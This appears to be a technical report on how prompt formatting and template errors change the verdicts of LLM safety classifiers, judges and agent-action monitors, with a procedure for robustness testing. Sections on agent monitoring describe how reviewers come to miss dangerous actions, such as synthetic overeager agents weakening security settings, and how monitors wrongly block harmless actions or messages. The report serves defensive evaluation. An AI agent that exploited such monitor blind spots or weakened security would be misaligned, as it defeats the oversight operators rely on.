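The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers examined it. The paper said the 75 items came from public benchmarks, but the researchers had typed them into the program's source code. Two other faults produced results that looked like findings about the models.

The first was in an instruction for checking facts: "Does this response contain factual errors? Answer NO (accurate) or YES (has errors)." The other four instructions asked whether the response was correct, so YES meant the opposite. A judge that understood both questions would answer YES to one and NO to the other, and the software would record a flip.

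Tests that included this reversed instruction gave a flip rate near 37 percent for all thirteen judges. Five instructions form ten possible pairs, four of which include the reversed one. If the pairs were equally common, a judge that answered every question correctly would appear to flip on 40 percent of items. The nearly constant rate revealed the fault, since thirteen different models should not all be equally unstable. Someone who saw only the 37 percent could have concluded that language models are highly sensitive to wording. The researchers have since withdrawn the data behind the figure, but they stand by this reasoning.

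The other fault was that the correct candidate came first in every comparison between two passages or two responses. A judge that answered "A" without reading anything would have been perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. Twelve of the thirteen judges answered "A" every time. The researchers then swapped the candidates in about half of the pairs, and eleven judges still answered only "A". At that stage, the paper attributed this to a bias towards the first position.

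That finding did not replicate well on the rebuilt benchmark. No judge came close to always choosing one letter, although the benchmark included at least seven of the same models. The earlier pattern probably came from the test itself, even after the swap.

The rebuilding introduced new faults:

- The program rotated through the pairs of instructions in step with the correct answers, so the choice of instructions gave the answer away. A judge that always answered YES would have seemed to have a strong preference for certain wordings.
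- Some chatbot responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.
- To stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer response, the researchers removed some of the comparisons that a longer response had won. They chose which to remove by how clearly the human annotators had agreed, and this left one group of comparisons much harder than the other.

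The labels and summary statistics looked normal in all three cases. The researchers found the faults by calculating how well a program with no understanding would score and by looking for patterns that predicted the answers. On the final version, always answering "A" is right 50 percent of the time, and choosing the longer candidate is right 48 to 51 percent. The best of these shortcuts, choosing the passage that shares more words with the query, is right 54 percent of the time, which is within the range expected from chance.

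### Fifty repeats of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) used fewer questions and repeated each one many more times. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the question. This flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. If 10 of 50 runs go against the majority, the flip rate is 20 percent, but two randomly chosen runs disagree about a third of the time.

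Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The main test also varied which answer came first, so some of its flips may be due to the change in order and would not occur if the prompts were identical.

In a smaller test of wording, both judges answered ten of the questions 20 times under each of two prompts, and the majority verdict differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. This count is not corrected for noise between repeated runs. If a judge prefers one answer with a probability of 60 percent, two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt would have opposite majorities about 19 percent of the time. Running a second batch with the first prompt would have shown how many changes to expect without any rewording.

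The two prompts also differed in their instructions, not only their wording. The first named criteria such as correctness and completeness, and only the second told the judge to think step by step. So the test is weaker evidence about equivalent prompts than JudgeSense, even though it repeats each item many more times.

Yagubyan recommends taking a majority vote over several runs. A single run matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6 percent of cases, and 11 runs raised this to 95 percent. For the less stable half of the questions, 15 runs reached 90 percent. (The abstract gives 15 as the number needed for 95 percent on these questions, which does not match the results.)

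Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces a judge's noise but does not remove the effect of wording. If a judge picks A 60 percent of the time under one prompt and B 60 percent of the time under another, adding runs makes the two majority verdicts more likely to disagree.

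## What a formatting shift does to moderation and monitoring

The harm from a changed verdict depends on what the operator's software does with it. The same shift in scores might block a harmless message, overload human reviewers, let an agent delete files, or make one chatbot look safer than another in a published comparison.

### Blocking messages

A hypothetical platform receives one million messages a day, 1 percent of them harmful. Its classifier misses 12 percent of the harmful messages and flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, and the software blocks everything flagged. In this example, one formatting fault raises the miss rate from 12 to 36 percent, the same rise that Eiras and colleagues found when they gave the HarmBench judge stories. A different fault raises the false alarm rate from 2 to 4 percent.

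| Per day | Before | Miss rate 36% | False alarm rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages passed | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 19,800 | 19,800 | 39,600 |
| All messages blocked | 28,600 | 26,200 | 48,400 |
| Harmful share of blocked messages | 31% | 24% | 18% |

The first fault lets through 2,400 more harmful messages a day, and the second blocks 19,800 more harmless ones. Harmless messages are 99 times as common, so one extra percentage point on the false alarm rate affects 9,900 messages, while one on the miss rate affects 100. The operator still has to decide how many wrongly blocked messages are as bad as one missed harmful message.

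The extra misses are also harder to notice than the extra false alarms. They reduce the number of blocked messages by 8 percent, which operators could mistake for ordinary daily variation, while the extra false alarms increase it by 69 percent. People whose messages the software blocks can complain, but someone who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

The example assumes that the fault affects all traffic. A template error does this because the software uses the template for every message. If the classifier is instead sensitive to a particular style, the fault affects only messages in that style. If stories made up 5 percent of the platform's harmful messages and the miss rate for stories rose by 24 percentage points, the classifier would miss 120 more harmful messages a day, not 2,400.

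### Filling the review queue

Suppose the same platform sends flagged messages to human reviewers, who can read 30,000 a day. They can read all 28,600 messages that the classifier normally flags each day. When the false alarm rate doubles, the classifier flags 48,400, and the reviewers can read only 62 percent of them. If they pick messages at random, about 3,350 of the 8,800 harmful messages that the classifier caught go unread, and the backlog grows by 18,400 messages a day. A rise in false alarms can therefore delay action on harmful messages even though the classifier catches as many as before.

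A formatting change affects reviewers less if they start with the highest-scoring messages. If the change adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same and they read the same 30,000 messages, but if it raises scores more for some kinds of message than for others, they read a different set.

Some operators let the guard decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. This works only if the guard's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which can stop being true in an unfamiliar format. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard with a penalty for misplaced confidence, then tested it on records of AI agents in a format it had not seen. The guard was confident enough to decide 73 percent of the cases, leaving 27 percent for review. When trained without the penalty, it decided only 34 percent, which would have sent reviewers about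 two and a half times as many cases, but the decisions it made were more accurate.

### Why a new template needs a new threshold

Operators usually choose a monitor's threshold by measuring false alarms under one template. In an invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful transcripts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the harmless scores have a mean of 0 and the harmful scores a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of the harmless transcripts and 75 percent of the harmful ones.

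The operator then changes the template and keeps the threshold:

| Effect of the new template | False alarm rate | Harmful transcripts detected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 1.0% | 57% |

If all the scores shift by 0.5, the monitor still separates the two groups as well as before, and moving the threshold by the same amount restores both original rates. The operator can find the new threshold without harmful examples by running the monitor with the new template on a large sample of harmless transcripts and taking the score that 1 percent of them exceed.

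That procedure fails in the last case. Because the scores for harmless transcripts have not changed, it gives the old threshold of 2.33, and the false alarm rate looks normal even though detection has fallen to 57 percent. Finding the drop requires scoring transcripts already known to be harmful.

Corrections to a monitor's probabilities can also fail to carry over to new data. Pham and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on their own data and tested it on agent records from another source. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, was 22.4 points with temperature scaling and 26.4 for the guard trained without any calibration step. An operator who reads a score as a probability should therefore recheck its calibration after a change of format, even if a correction worked well before.

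### Watching agents

A wrong verdict on an agent's action can interrupt a long task or let the agent do lasting damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a second model decides whether to allow the action. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

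With so few denials, even a small shift would be noticeable. If a formatting change reversed 2 percent of the 713 approvals, it would add 14 denials, tripling their number. Wrong denials also become more likely over a long task. If each harmless action has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrongly denied, a task with 50 such actions has a 39 percent chance of at least one wrong denial. At 3 percent per action, the chance is 78 percent.

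The operator would learn much less about misses from approval statistics. On a set of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent did things like weaken security settings, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent. If a new template lowered that to 80 percent, about twice as many dangerous actions would get through. But such actions are rare in ordinary use, so the overall approval rate would barely change. Trębacz and colleagues built synthetic cases for this reason.

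Monitors also have to read agent records that look nothing like a chat. The same leak of private data might appear as a user's request, as a tool call in the middle of a long log, or as a message from one agent to another. Pham and colleagues tested guards on one benchmark of agent trajectories and two in which the guard must apply a supplied policy. The scores are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught and has a maximum of 100:

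| Guard | Main training material | ATBench (agent trajectories) | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and responses | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent trajectories | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Five formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

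If all of Llama Guard's alarms on ATBench were correct, its F1 of 7.3 would mean that it caught about 4 percent of the unsafe trajectories. An operator who used a guard that worked well on chats to monitor agent logs could get almost no protection.

The benchmarks also contain different cases from the chat tests, so these scores do not isolate the effect of format. A tool call can be dangerous for reasons that never arise in conversation. The training experiment is more informative. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations, agent traces and multi-agent traces, to be used alongside the original prompts and responses. During training, they rewarded the guard for representing versions of the same case similarly and different cases differently. A guard trained on the same cases without that reward had an average F1 20.5 points lower on the three benchmarks.

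Before training, the guard seems to have organized its inputs largely by format. The nearest neighbour of a text in its internal representation was another version of the same case only 3 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after training. The researchers do not report how many verdicts flipped between versions of a case, which would be the most direct measure of a monitor's sensitivity.

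### Scoring models in safety evaluations

Researchers often measure a chatbot's safety by the share of its responses that a judge labels harmful. A formatting change that raises this share equally for every chatbot doesn't change their ranking, but if the effect varies between chatbots, a less safe chatbot can rank above a safer one.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had judges mark how well AI agents chose their tools, supplied the tools' inputs, ordered the calls and covered the user's request. The researchers compared these marks with those of a fixed program that had the correct sequence of calls. Agreement of 100 percent means the marks were identical. A monitor that checks tool calls reads similar material, although the task here is not safety classification.

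When Qwen3-32B judged the work of Llama-3.3-70B, replacing a structured prompt with a free-form one lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged the work of SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, the free-form prompt lowered agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but raised it by 0.8 on hard ones. In separate tests, changing the judge's temperature or turning its reasoning off changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. However, the structured prompt included a rubric for each mark, so some of its advantage may come from clearer instructions and not from the layout.

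A different edit affected the judging of some agents more than others. When the judges had no reference answer, the standard prompt made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement on hard tasks by at most one point for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. Under the original prompt, the judges had given the weak agents too much credit for incorrect work. This edit changed the marking standard, and therefore the prompt's meaning, but a safety judge that defaults to "safe" could overrate the least safe chatbots in the same way.

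A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models to harmful requests. On balanced sets of responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A comparison of the two models based on its verdicts would therefore partly reflect the difference in its accuracy. Average accuracy also varied with the subject of the request.

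A new threshold would not fix this. On Llama's responses, the judge JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the researchers had elicited the responses. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the scores were normally distributed as in the monitor example, an AUC of 0.64 would put the mean scores of harmful and harmless responses only 0.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold with 1 percent false alarms would then catch about 3 percent of the harmful responses.

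These accuracies apply only to difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That filter removed the obvious refusals, which most judges would have classified correctly. People found 5,205 of the flagged responses, or 78 percent, harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) They also counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply but gave instructions that would not work, so a judge that flags only usable instructions could differ from the human labels simply because its definition of harm is narrower.

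### Incidents in production

The closest documented case of a prompt change altering verdicts in production involves the Codex reviewer. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new reviewer prompt. Four days later, the company restored the earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression", according to the release note quoted in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post about Codex. The post reports that the reviewer had treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, but it gives no false alarm rate.

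OpenAI reversed all three changes together, so the release note does not show whether the request format, the policy's content or something else caused the errors. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation links to the policy and template in a public repository, so an outsider could run the old and new versions on the same actions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Other incident reports give less detail about the cause. OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023) records that the company's moderation service returned incorrect scores to developers in September 2023. The company fixed the problem by reverting to an earlier version about 31 hours after its first notice, but did not explain what had caused it. In autumn 2026, Meta restricted accounts or pages belonging to the Brazilian president's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a US Senate candidate.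 The company blamed errors in its systems each time, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). A faulty prompt would fit that explanation, but so would a badly chosen threshold or a bad training label.

*A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Discord's moderation system wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and July 2026. The bug involved images rather than a text template. According to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, the system mistook grid-like images such as chessboards and spreadsheets for harmful content, and the bans bypassed human review.

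A fault that stops the classifier is easier to catch. In April 2026, a configuration change at the transcription company AssemblyAI made every request that used its content safety feature fail. Engineers ended the problem in under two hours, according to AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026), while Discord's fault lasted about two months. A handful of incidents can't establish a pattern. But failed requests produce errors that software can count, while a wrong verdict looks like any other, as it did with the misbuilt Llama Guard prompts.

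Customers may also be unable to find out that a provider has changed anything. In the Microsoft forum thread *updates to content filtering* (2025), a customer asked for a history of updates to the Azure OpenAI content filter after their results changed. Amira Bedhiafi, a volunteer moderator, replied that there was no public changelog. There is no public evidence on how often formatting faults alter moderation decisions, and the few published incidents can't be used to estimate a rate.

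### When several layers share one fault

Operators often check content more than once, for example by screening both the user's request and the chatbot's reply. In a hypothetical system where each check independently misses 12 percent of harmful exchanges, 1.4 percent get past both. If a formatting fault raises one check's miss rate to 36 percent, 4.3 percent get through. If the fault raises both miss rates to 36 percent and the misses stay independent, 13 percent get through, nine times the original share. The share could reach 36 percent if both checks missed the same exchanges.

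Two checks are likely to share a fault if the same code fills their templates, tokenizes their prompts or reads their answers. Using different models does not help if that code sends both of them a damaged prompt. Two checks with separate code can still share a weakness if both models learned to treat stories as harmless.

Verma and colleagues found signs of a shared fault among their six judges. Without a reference answer, the judges gave the same mark 92.6 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent with one. The researchers attribute the higher figure to the prompt, which pushed all the judges towards full marks. On hard tasks without a reference, the six judges combined agreed with the program 79.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge.

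The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tended to misclassify the same responses. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell, in one case to 17 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, that accuracy would have stayed near its usual level of a little over half.

The order of the checks also matters. OpenAI's slower safety model, for example, can correct false alarms from the small classifiers that feed it, but it never receives the items they miss. Human review of flagged items has the same limitation, and so do appeals, because people appeal removals, not harmful posts that stayed up.

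Human reviewers do not depend on the prompt's separators or special tokens, so they can catch errors that several models share, provided the items reach them and there are enough reviewers. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees described "skeleton teams" to the *Guardian*. Meta rejects the criticism and says its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average. Even if that is right, an average from normal operation does not show how the systems would perform with a faulty prompt, which is when an independent check is most useful.

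Fixed software rules are also independent, because prompt formatting doesn't affect them. In the Codex snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. A badly formatted review prompt could let the agent take a dangerous action outside the sandbox, but it could not loosen the limits inside it.

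## How to test a safety classifier for formatting robustness

Formatting errors often produce verdicts that look normal, so an operator has to test for them deliberately. The procedure below starts by checking the tokens the model receives and ends with deciding whether to deploy a change. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a safety classifier. Steps marked "inference" in the table are based on reasoning from related results.

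| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the tokens the model receives with the developer's reference | Published cases of template errors |
| 2. Run fixed items with known verdicts after every change of model, library or server | Published practice for chat models; inference for classifiers |
| 3. List the allowed changes by kind, and have people confirm that they preserve the meaning | Published experiments |
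| 4. Include changes that should alter the verdict | Published experiments |
| 5. Repeat identical prompts | Published experiments |
| 6. Hold the threshold fixed and count flips in each direction | Inference from how thresholds work |
| 7. Report the worst format's error rates, with paired intervals | Standard statistics; the focus on the worst format is inference |
| 8. Run the test in the real serving system | Published cases |
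| 9. Base the pass rule on the cost of each error | Inference |

### Comparing tokens with the reference

An engineer should record the token numbers at the model server, because a newline that is visible in the application's code can disappear during tokenization. The engineer then builds the same conversation with the developer's own code and looks for the first difference:

```python
from itertools import zip_longest

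for case in cases:
    expected = reference_tokens(case)  # developer's own code
    actual = captured_tokens(case)     # logged at the model server
    for i, (e, a) in enumerate(zip_longest(expected, actual)):
        if e != a:
            print(case.name, "first difference at token", i, e, a)
            break
```

The automated tests of chat-bricks, a library of chat templates, work similarly. According to the library's *Verification & correctness*, they require byte-for-byte agreement with the Hugging Face template, with and without system messages and tools, and the same token IDs as the official tokenizer. Test cases for a safety classifier should include a user message alone, a message with a reply, a long exchange, an empty message and a message that begins with a space.

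Tests on isolated strings can miss chat template errors, so full conversations need testing too. When a contributor proposed a new tokenizer file for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model, a reviewer on Hugging Face encoded 1,016 strings with the old and new versions and found no mismatches. The change would still have broken chat formatting, because the new configuration contained no chat template. In another Hugging Face proposal, a contributor reported that a community-made template for the same model differed from the developer's encoder in every conversation that declared tools.

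### Running fixed items after every change

A developer's reference can be wrong, as the example code for Llama Guard 2 was, and hosted services may not reveal their tokens. The operator therefore also needs perhaps 50 test items with known verdicts, covering every category in the policy and including some items near the threshold. It also helps to store the scores. If the score of an obviously harmful item falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but something has probably changed in the prompt or the model.

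Developers of chat models already run tests like this. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the results of Moonshot's service using vLLM, a program for serving models. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The engineer called the first results from vLLM "broken". Moonshot later released a test suite with its Kimi K2.6 model so that users could check their own deployments. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists reference scores and the sampling settings used to produce them.

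Willison (2025) notes that such a suite is harder to build because models aren't deterministic, even at a temperature of 0. One changed verdict near the threshold may therefore be noise, so the engineer should rerun the item several times before attributing the change to the update. A changed verdict on an obvious item is worth investigating immediately.

### Choosing the changes

The operator next lists plausible changes to the separators, label words, policy layout and form of the judged text. Template errors, such as omitting the guard's own start marker, belong in a separate list. Testing them shows how much damage they would do, but a guard should not fail a robustness test because it performs badly on them.

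Testers should confirm that each change preserves the meaning. For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had a language model write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions. Human checkers accepted 90 percent for one benchmark and 84 percent for another. Removing the bad paraphrases barely affected the ranking of the models, so Mizrahi and colleagues consider manual checking unnecessary for rankings. Checking matters more for a flip rate, because if 10 percent of the rewrites changed the correct verdict, even a perfect classifier would show a flip rate of 10 percent.

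The test also needs changes that should alter the verdict, because a classifier that ignores its input would also give stable verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organization RAND that makes both types of change. The paper reports tests of four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the tool rewrote a response to reverse its correct label, the judges gave the new label in an average of 63 percent of cases on HarmBench and 50 percent on FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety.

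Some of those failures could be due to faults in the rewrites, which GPT-4o mini produced, though reviewers accepted the rewrites for these two benchmarks without edits. On a third benchmark, AgentHarm, reviewers edited 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were supposed to contain a new violation, mainly because the safety training of the model writing them interfered. An operator who generates harmful test items automatically is likely to have the same problem.

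### Measuring the effect

The results from Dev and colleagues also show why a test must repeat identical prompts. They changed only the blank lines, spaces or indentation in a response and checked whether the judge still gave the expected label:

| Benchmark | Layout changed | Identical input repeated | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50–62% | 68% | 72% |
| FORTRESS | 73–83% | 83% | 58% |

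Without the repeats, a score of 50 percent would look like a very large formatting effect, but the judges also failed to give the expected label for 32 percent of the unchanged HarmBench items. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting lowers reliability more than paraphrasing does. Their results on HarmBench support this, but their results on FORTRESS contradict it. Dev and colleagues selected only about ten responses from each benchmark, so a single response could change a judge's score by up to ten points.

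*Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of the variation due to prompts as an upper bound, because the estimate can include the same noise.

Two runs of each version are enough to estimate an average over thousands of items, and JudgeSense used two, but determining the verdict on a single item takes more. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers in 92.5 percent of cases, and the paper recommends at least three. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a model's failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. The last two papers tested chatbots, so a classifier that answers with one word may need fewer.

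The test should use the production threshold. Choosing a new threshold for each format would hide the shift that users would experience. After measuring that shift, the operator can run a second analysis with a new threshold to see whether recalibration would fix it.

Flips should be counted in each direction, because newly missed and newly caught items cancel in the miss rate. Suppose that b of n harmful items are newly missed under the new format and c are newly caught. Then:

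- The change in the miss rate is (b − c) / n.
- Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.
- The 95 percent interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Under format B, the invented classifier in the first section missed 22 of 200 harmful items that it had previously caught, and caught 12 that it had previously missed. Its miss rate rose by 5 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 10.7, so the test did not establish that format B was worse. This interval pairs the two results for each item, which removes the variation from some items being harder than others. Treating the two runs as separate samples would widen it to between −3.2 and 13.2.

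An interval that excludes zero can still come from too little data. *SAGE* (2026) reports that wrapping requests in Markdown lowered GPT-5 mini's score for redirecting users to something safe by 0.50, with a paired interval from −0.875 to −0.125. That estimate came from four pairs of requests, and *SAGE* warns against generalizing from it.

### No flips in 300 items

Suppose a formatting change alters none of a classifier's verdicts on 300 test items. If the true flip rate, the share of verdicts that the change alters, is p and the items are independent, the probability of seeing no flips is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability equals 0.05 when p = 0.0099, so the result is still compatible with a true flip rate of about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. On a platform with one million messages a day, that rate could change up to about 10,000 verdicts daily.

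If no verdict flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is about 3 divided by the number of items. A limit of 0.1 percent therefore requires about 3,000 items without a flip. If the classifier flips on one of the 300 items, the limit rises from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The 300 messages must be independent. Testing 30 messages in ten formats produces 300 comparisons, but they come from only 30 independent messages. Harmful and harmless messages also need separate samples. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 300 messages contains about three harmful ones, too few to reliably estimate how often the classifier misses harmful messages.

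Researchers face the same limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of rare errors in tasks such as mathematics, found that some models failed so rarely on certain templates that measuring the rate would have taken more tests than was feasible. It reports no estimates for those pairs of model and template, and does not treat their failure rate as zero.

### Testing in the live system

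A test in a notebook can miss faults in the server, the numerical precision or the code that reads the answer. JudgeSense found that an agent harness added noise that direct calls did not have, and vLLM's default setup gave different results from Moonshot's service. The final test should therefore use the same software and settings as production.

A team can run the new version on a copy of live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Reviewers then have to label only the messages whose verdict changes, because the others don't affect the difference between the two versions. If 400 of 100,000 messages change verdict, labelling those 400 is enough to calculate how many more harmful messages the new version misses and how many more harmless ones it blocks. The total number of misses remains unknown, because reviewers don't label the harmful messages that both versions pass.

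### Averages and worst cases

Work on multi-prompt evaluation, which scores a model over many prompts instead of one, offers several ways to combine results. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and propose a different measure for each purpose:

- The best score over all prompts suits a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it.
- The average suits a company releasing a model that other people will prompt in their own ways.
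- A combined score, best × (1 − (best − average)), suits a platform that needs both.

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a best score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, which gives a combined score of 0.32. None of these measures includes the score on the worst prompt, which matters more in moderation. If a classifier misses 12 percent of harmful messages under nine formats and 36 percent under a tenth, the average miss rate is 14.4 percent, but an operator using the tenth format misses 36 percent. A classifier's developer could reasonably publish an average together with a bad case, while an operator needs the worst result across the changes its own engineers might make.

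Measuring every format in full is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval, which borrows a model from educational testing. In the simplest version, each format has a quality θ and each item a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(β − θ)).

The program tests a small, balanced sample of format-item pairs, estimates θ for each format and β for each item, and uses them to predict the answers for the remaining pairs. With 100 formats and 300 items, testing every pair would take 30,000 answers. Maia Polo and colleagues tried budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers per task. With 200, they could usually estimate the median format accurately, but extreme formats took more.

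They also gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of a judging prompt. The ranking of the four chatbots it compared changed under 36 percent of them.

The simplest version uses a single θ to rate a format as better or worse on all items, but a format that makes a safety classifier more lenient improves its verdicts on harmless items and worsens them on harmful ones. The operator could fit harmless and harmful items separately, or model the probability of a flag instead of a correct answer, so that θ measures how readily the classifier flags items under that format. Both options are inferences that no one appears to have tested.

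### A fixed set or a search

A fixed set of formats lets an operator compare this month's classifier with last month's, but it can easily miss the worst format. A search such as FormatSpread is more likely to find it. Mizrahi and colleagues used a simpler search to look for the best of about 175 prompts. They tested every prompt on ten items, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on all the remaining items. With 300 items, this takes 5,550 answers, compared with 52,500 for testing every prompt on every item. Keeping the prompts with the most errors at each stage would make this a search for the worst prompt.

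A longer search for the worst format tends to find a worse one, so results are comparable only between searches of the same length. Chance also makes the worst format look worse than it is. Suppose 20 formats all have a true miss rate of 12 percent, and the operator tests each on a separate sample of 200 harmful items. The highest measured miss rate will be about 16 percent on average. Mizrahi and colleagues advise testing a chosen prompt on new items, and testing the worst format on new items corrects this exaggeration in the same way.

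Progress on the worst case is also hard to track, because a different format can become the worst. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this effect across user groups rather than formats. On a multilingual toxicity task, a new prompt raised balanced accuracy for Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points because German became the worst. An operator should record the change for each format as well as the change in the lowest score.

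*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing a format by comparing the lower ends of the confidence intervals instead of the average scores. This favours a format with reliably good results over one that did very well on a few items.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much each part of a test contributes to the error in its final score. Three judges assessed 141 chatbot responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, the interaction of wording and judge for 12.4 percent, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5 percent. The same rewording affected the judges differently, and those effects partly cancelled in the average, but they would not cancel for an operator with only one judge.

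Adding items does not remove this type of error. In Messing's analysis of human votes on chatbot responses, 95 percent intervals based on a single judge and prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time at 2,000 comparisons. More data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to that average. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which factors matter before spending the rest of the budget.

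### A completed result

The following result is invented. The classifier serves the hypothetical platform from the previous section, with the same traffic and error rates, and the operator considers missing one harmful message as bad as blocking 20 harmless ones. Each day's 1,200 missed harmful messages and 19,800 blocked harmless ones are therefore as bad as 1,200 × 20 + 19,800 = 43,800 blocked harmless messages.

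The operator allows a format change to increase cost by at most 10 percent, or 4,380 units. A format passes if the upper end of the 95 percent interval for that increase is below the limit.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Guard 2.1, template 14, threshold 0.5, temperature 0 |
| Token sequences matching the reference | 60 of 60 conversations |
| Fixed items with the expected verdict | 50 of 50 |
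| Formats accepted as equivalent by two reviewers | 3 of 3 |
| Verdicts that changed when they should | 188 of 200 (minimum 180) |
| Unreadable answers | 0 of 35,000 |

The operator tested 2,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages under each prompt:

| Prompt | Newly missed / caught | Newly flagged / cleared | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Added daily cost (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
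| Original, repeated | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 12.0% | 2.0% | 0 (−1,100 to 1,100) | Baseline |
| Newline after "User:" | 14 / 10 | 8 / 9 | 12.2% | 2.0% | 200 (−1,700 to 2,100) | Pass |
| Exceptions moved to the front | 58 / 18 | 6 / 16 | 14.0% | 1.8% | 2,000 (−500 to 4,500) | Fail |
| "Yes" and "No" as labels | 12 / 32 | 55 / 10 | 11.0% | 2.9% | 6,900 (3,500 to 10,300) | Fail |

The highest miss rate, 14.0 percent, and the highest false alarm rate, 2.9 percent, occur under different formats. The format that moves the exceptions fails only because the test is too small to rule out an excessive cost. With twice as many messages and the same proportions, the upper limit on its cost would fall to about 3,800 and the format would pass.

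The new labels reduce misses but fail because they flag too many harmless messages, which are much more common than harmful ones. A higher threshold might fix this, and the operator could then test the labels again.

The outcome depends heavily on how much worse the operator considers a miss than a false alarm. At a ratio of 100 to 1, with the same 10 percent rule, the new labels would pass and moving the exceptions would fail outright. The operator should therefore set the ratio before seeing the results. For the most serious categories, a separate limit on misses would keep a drop in false alarms from offsetting additional misses.

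### What to publish

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, ask researchers to publish at least:

- the exact template
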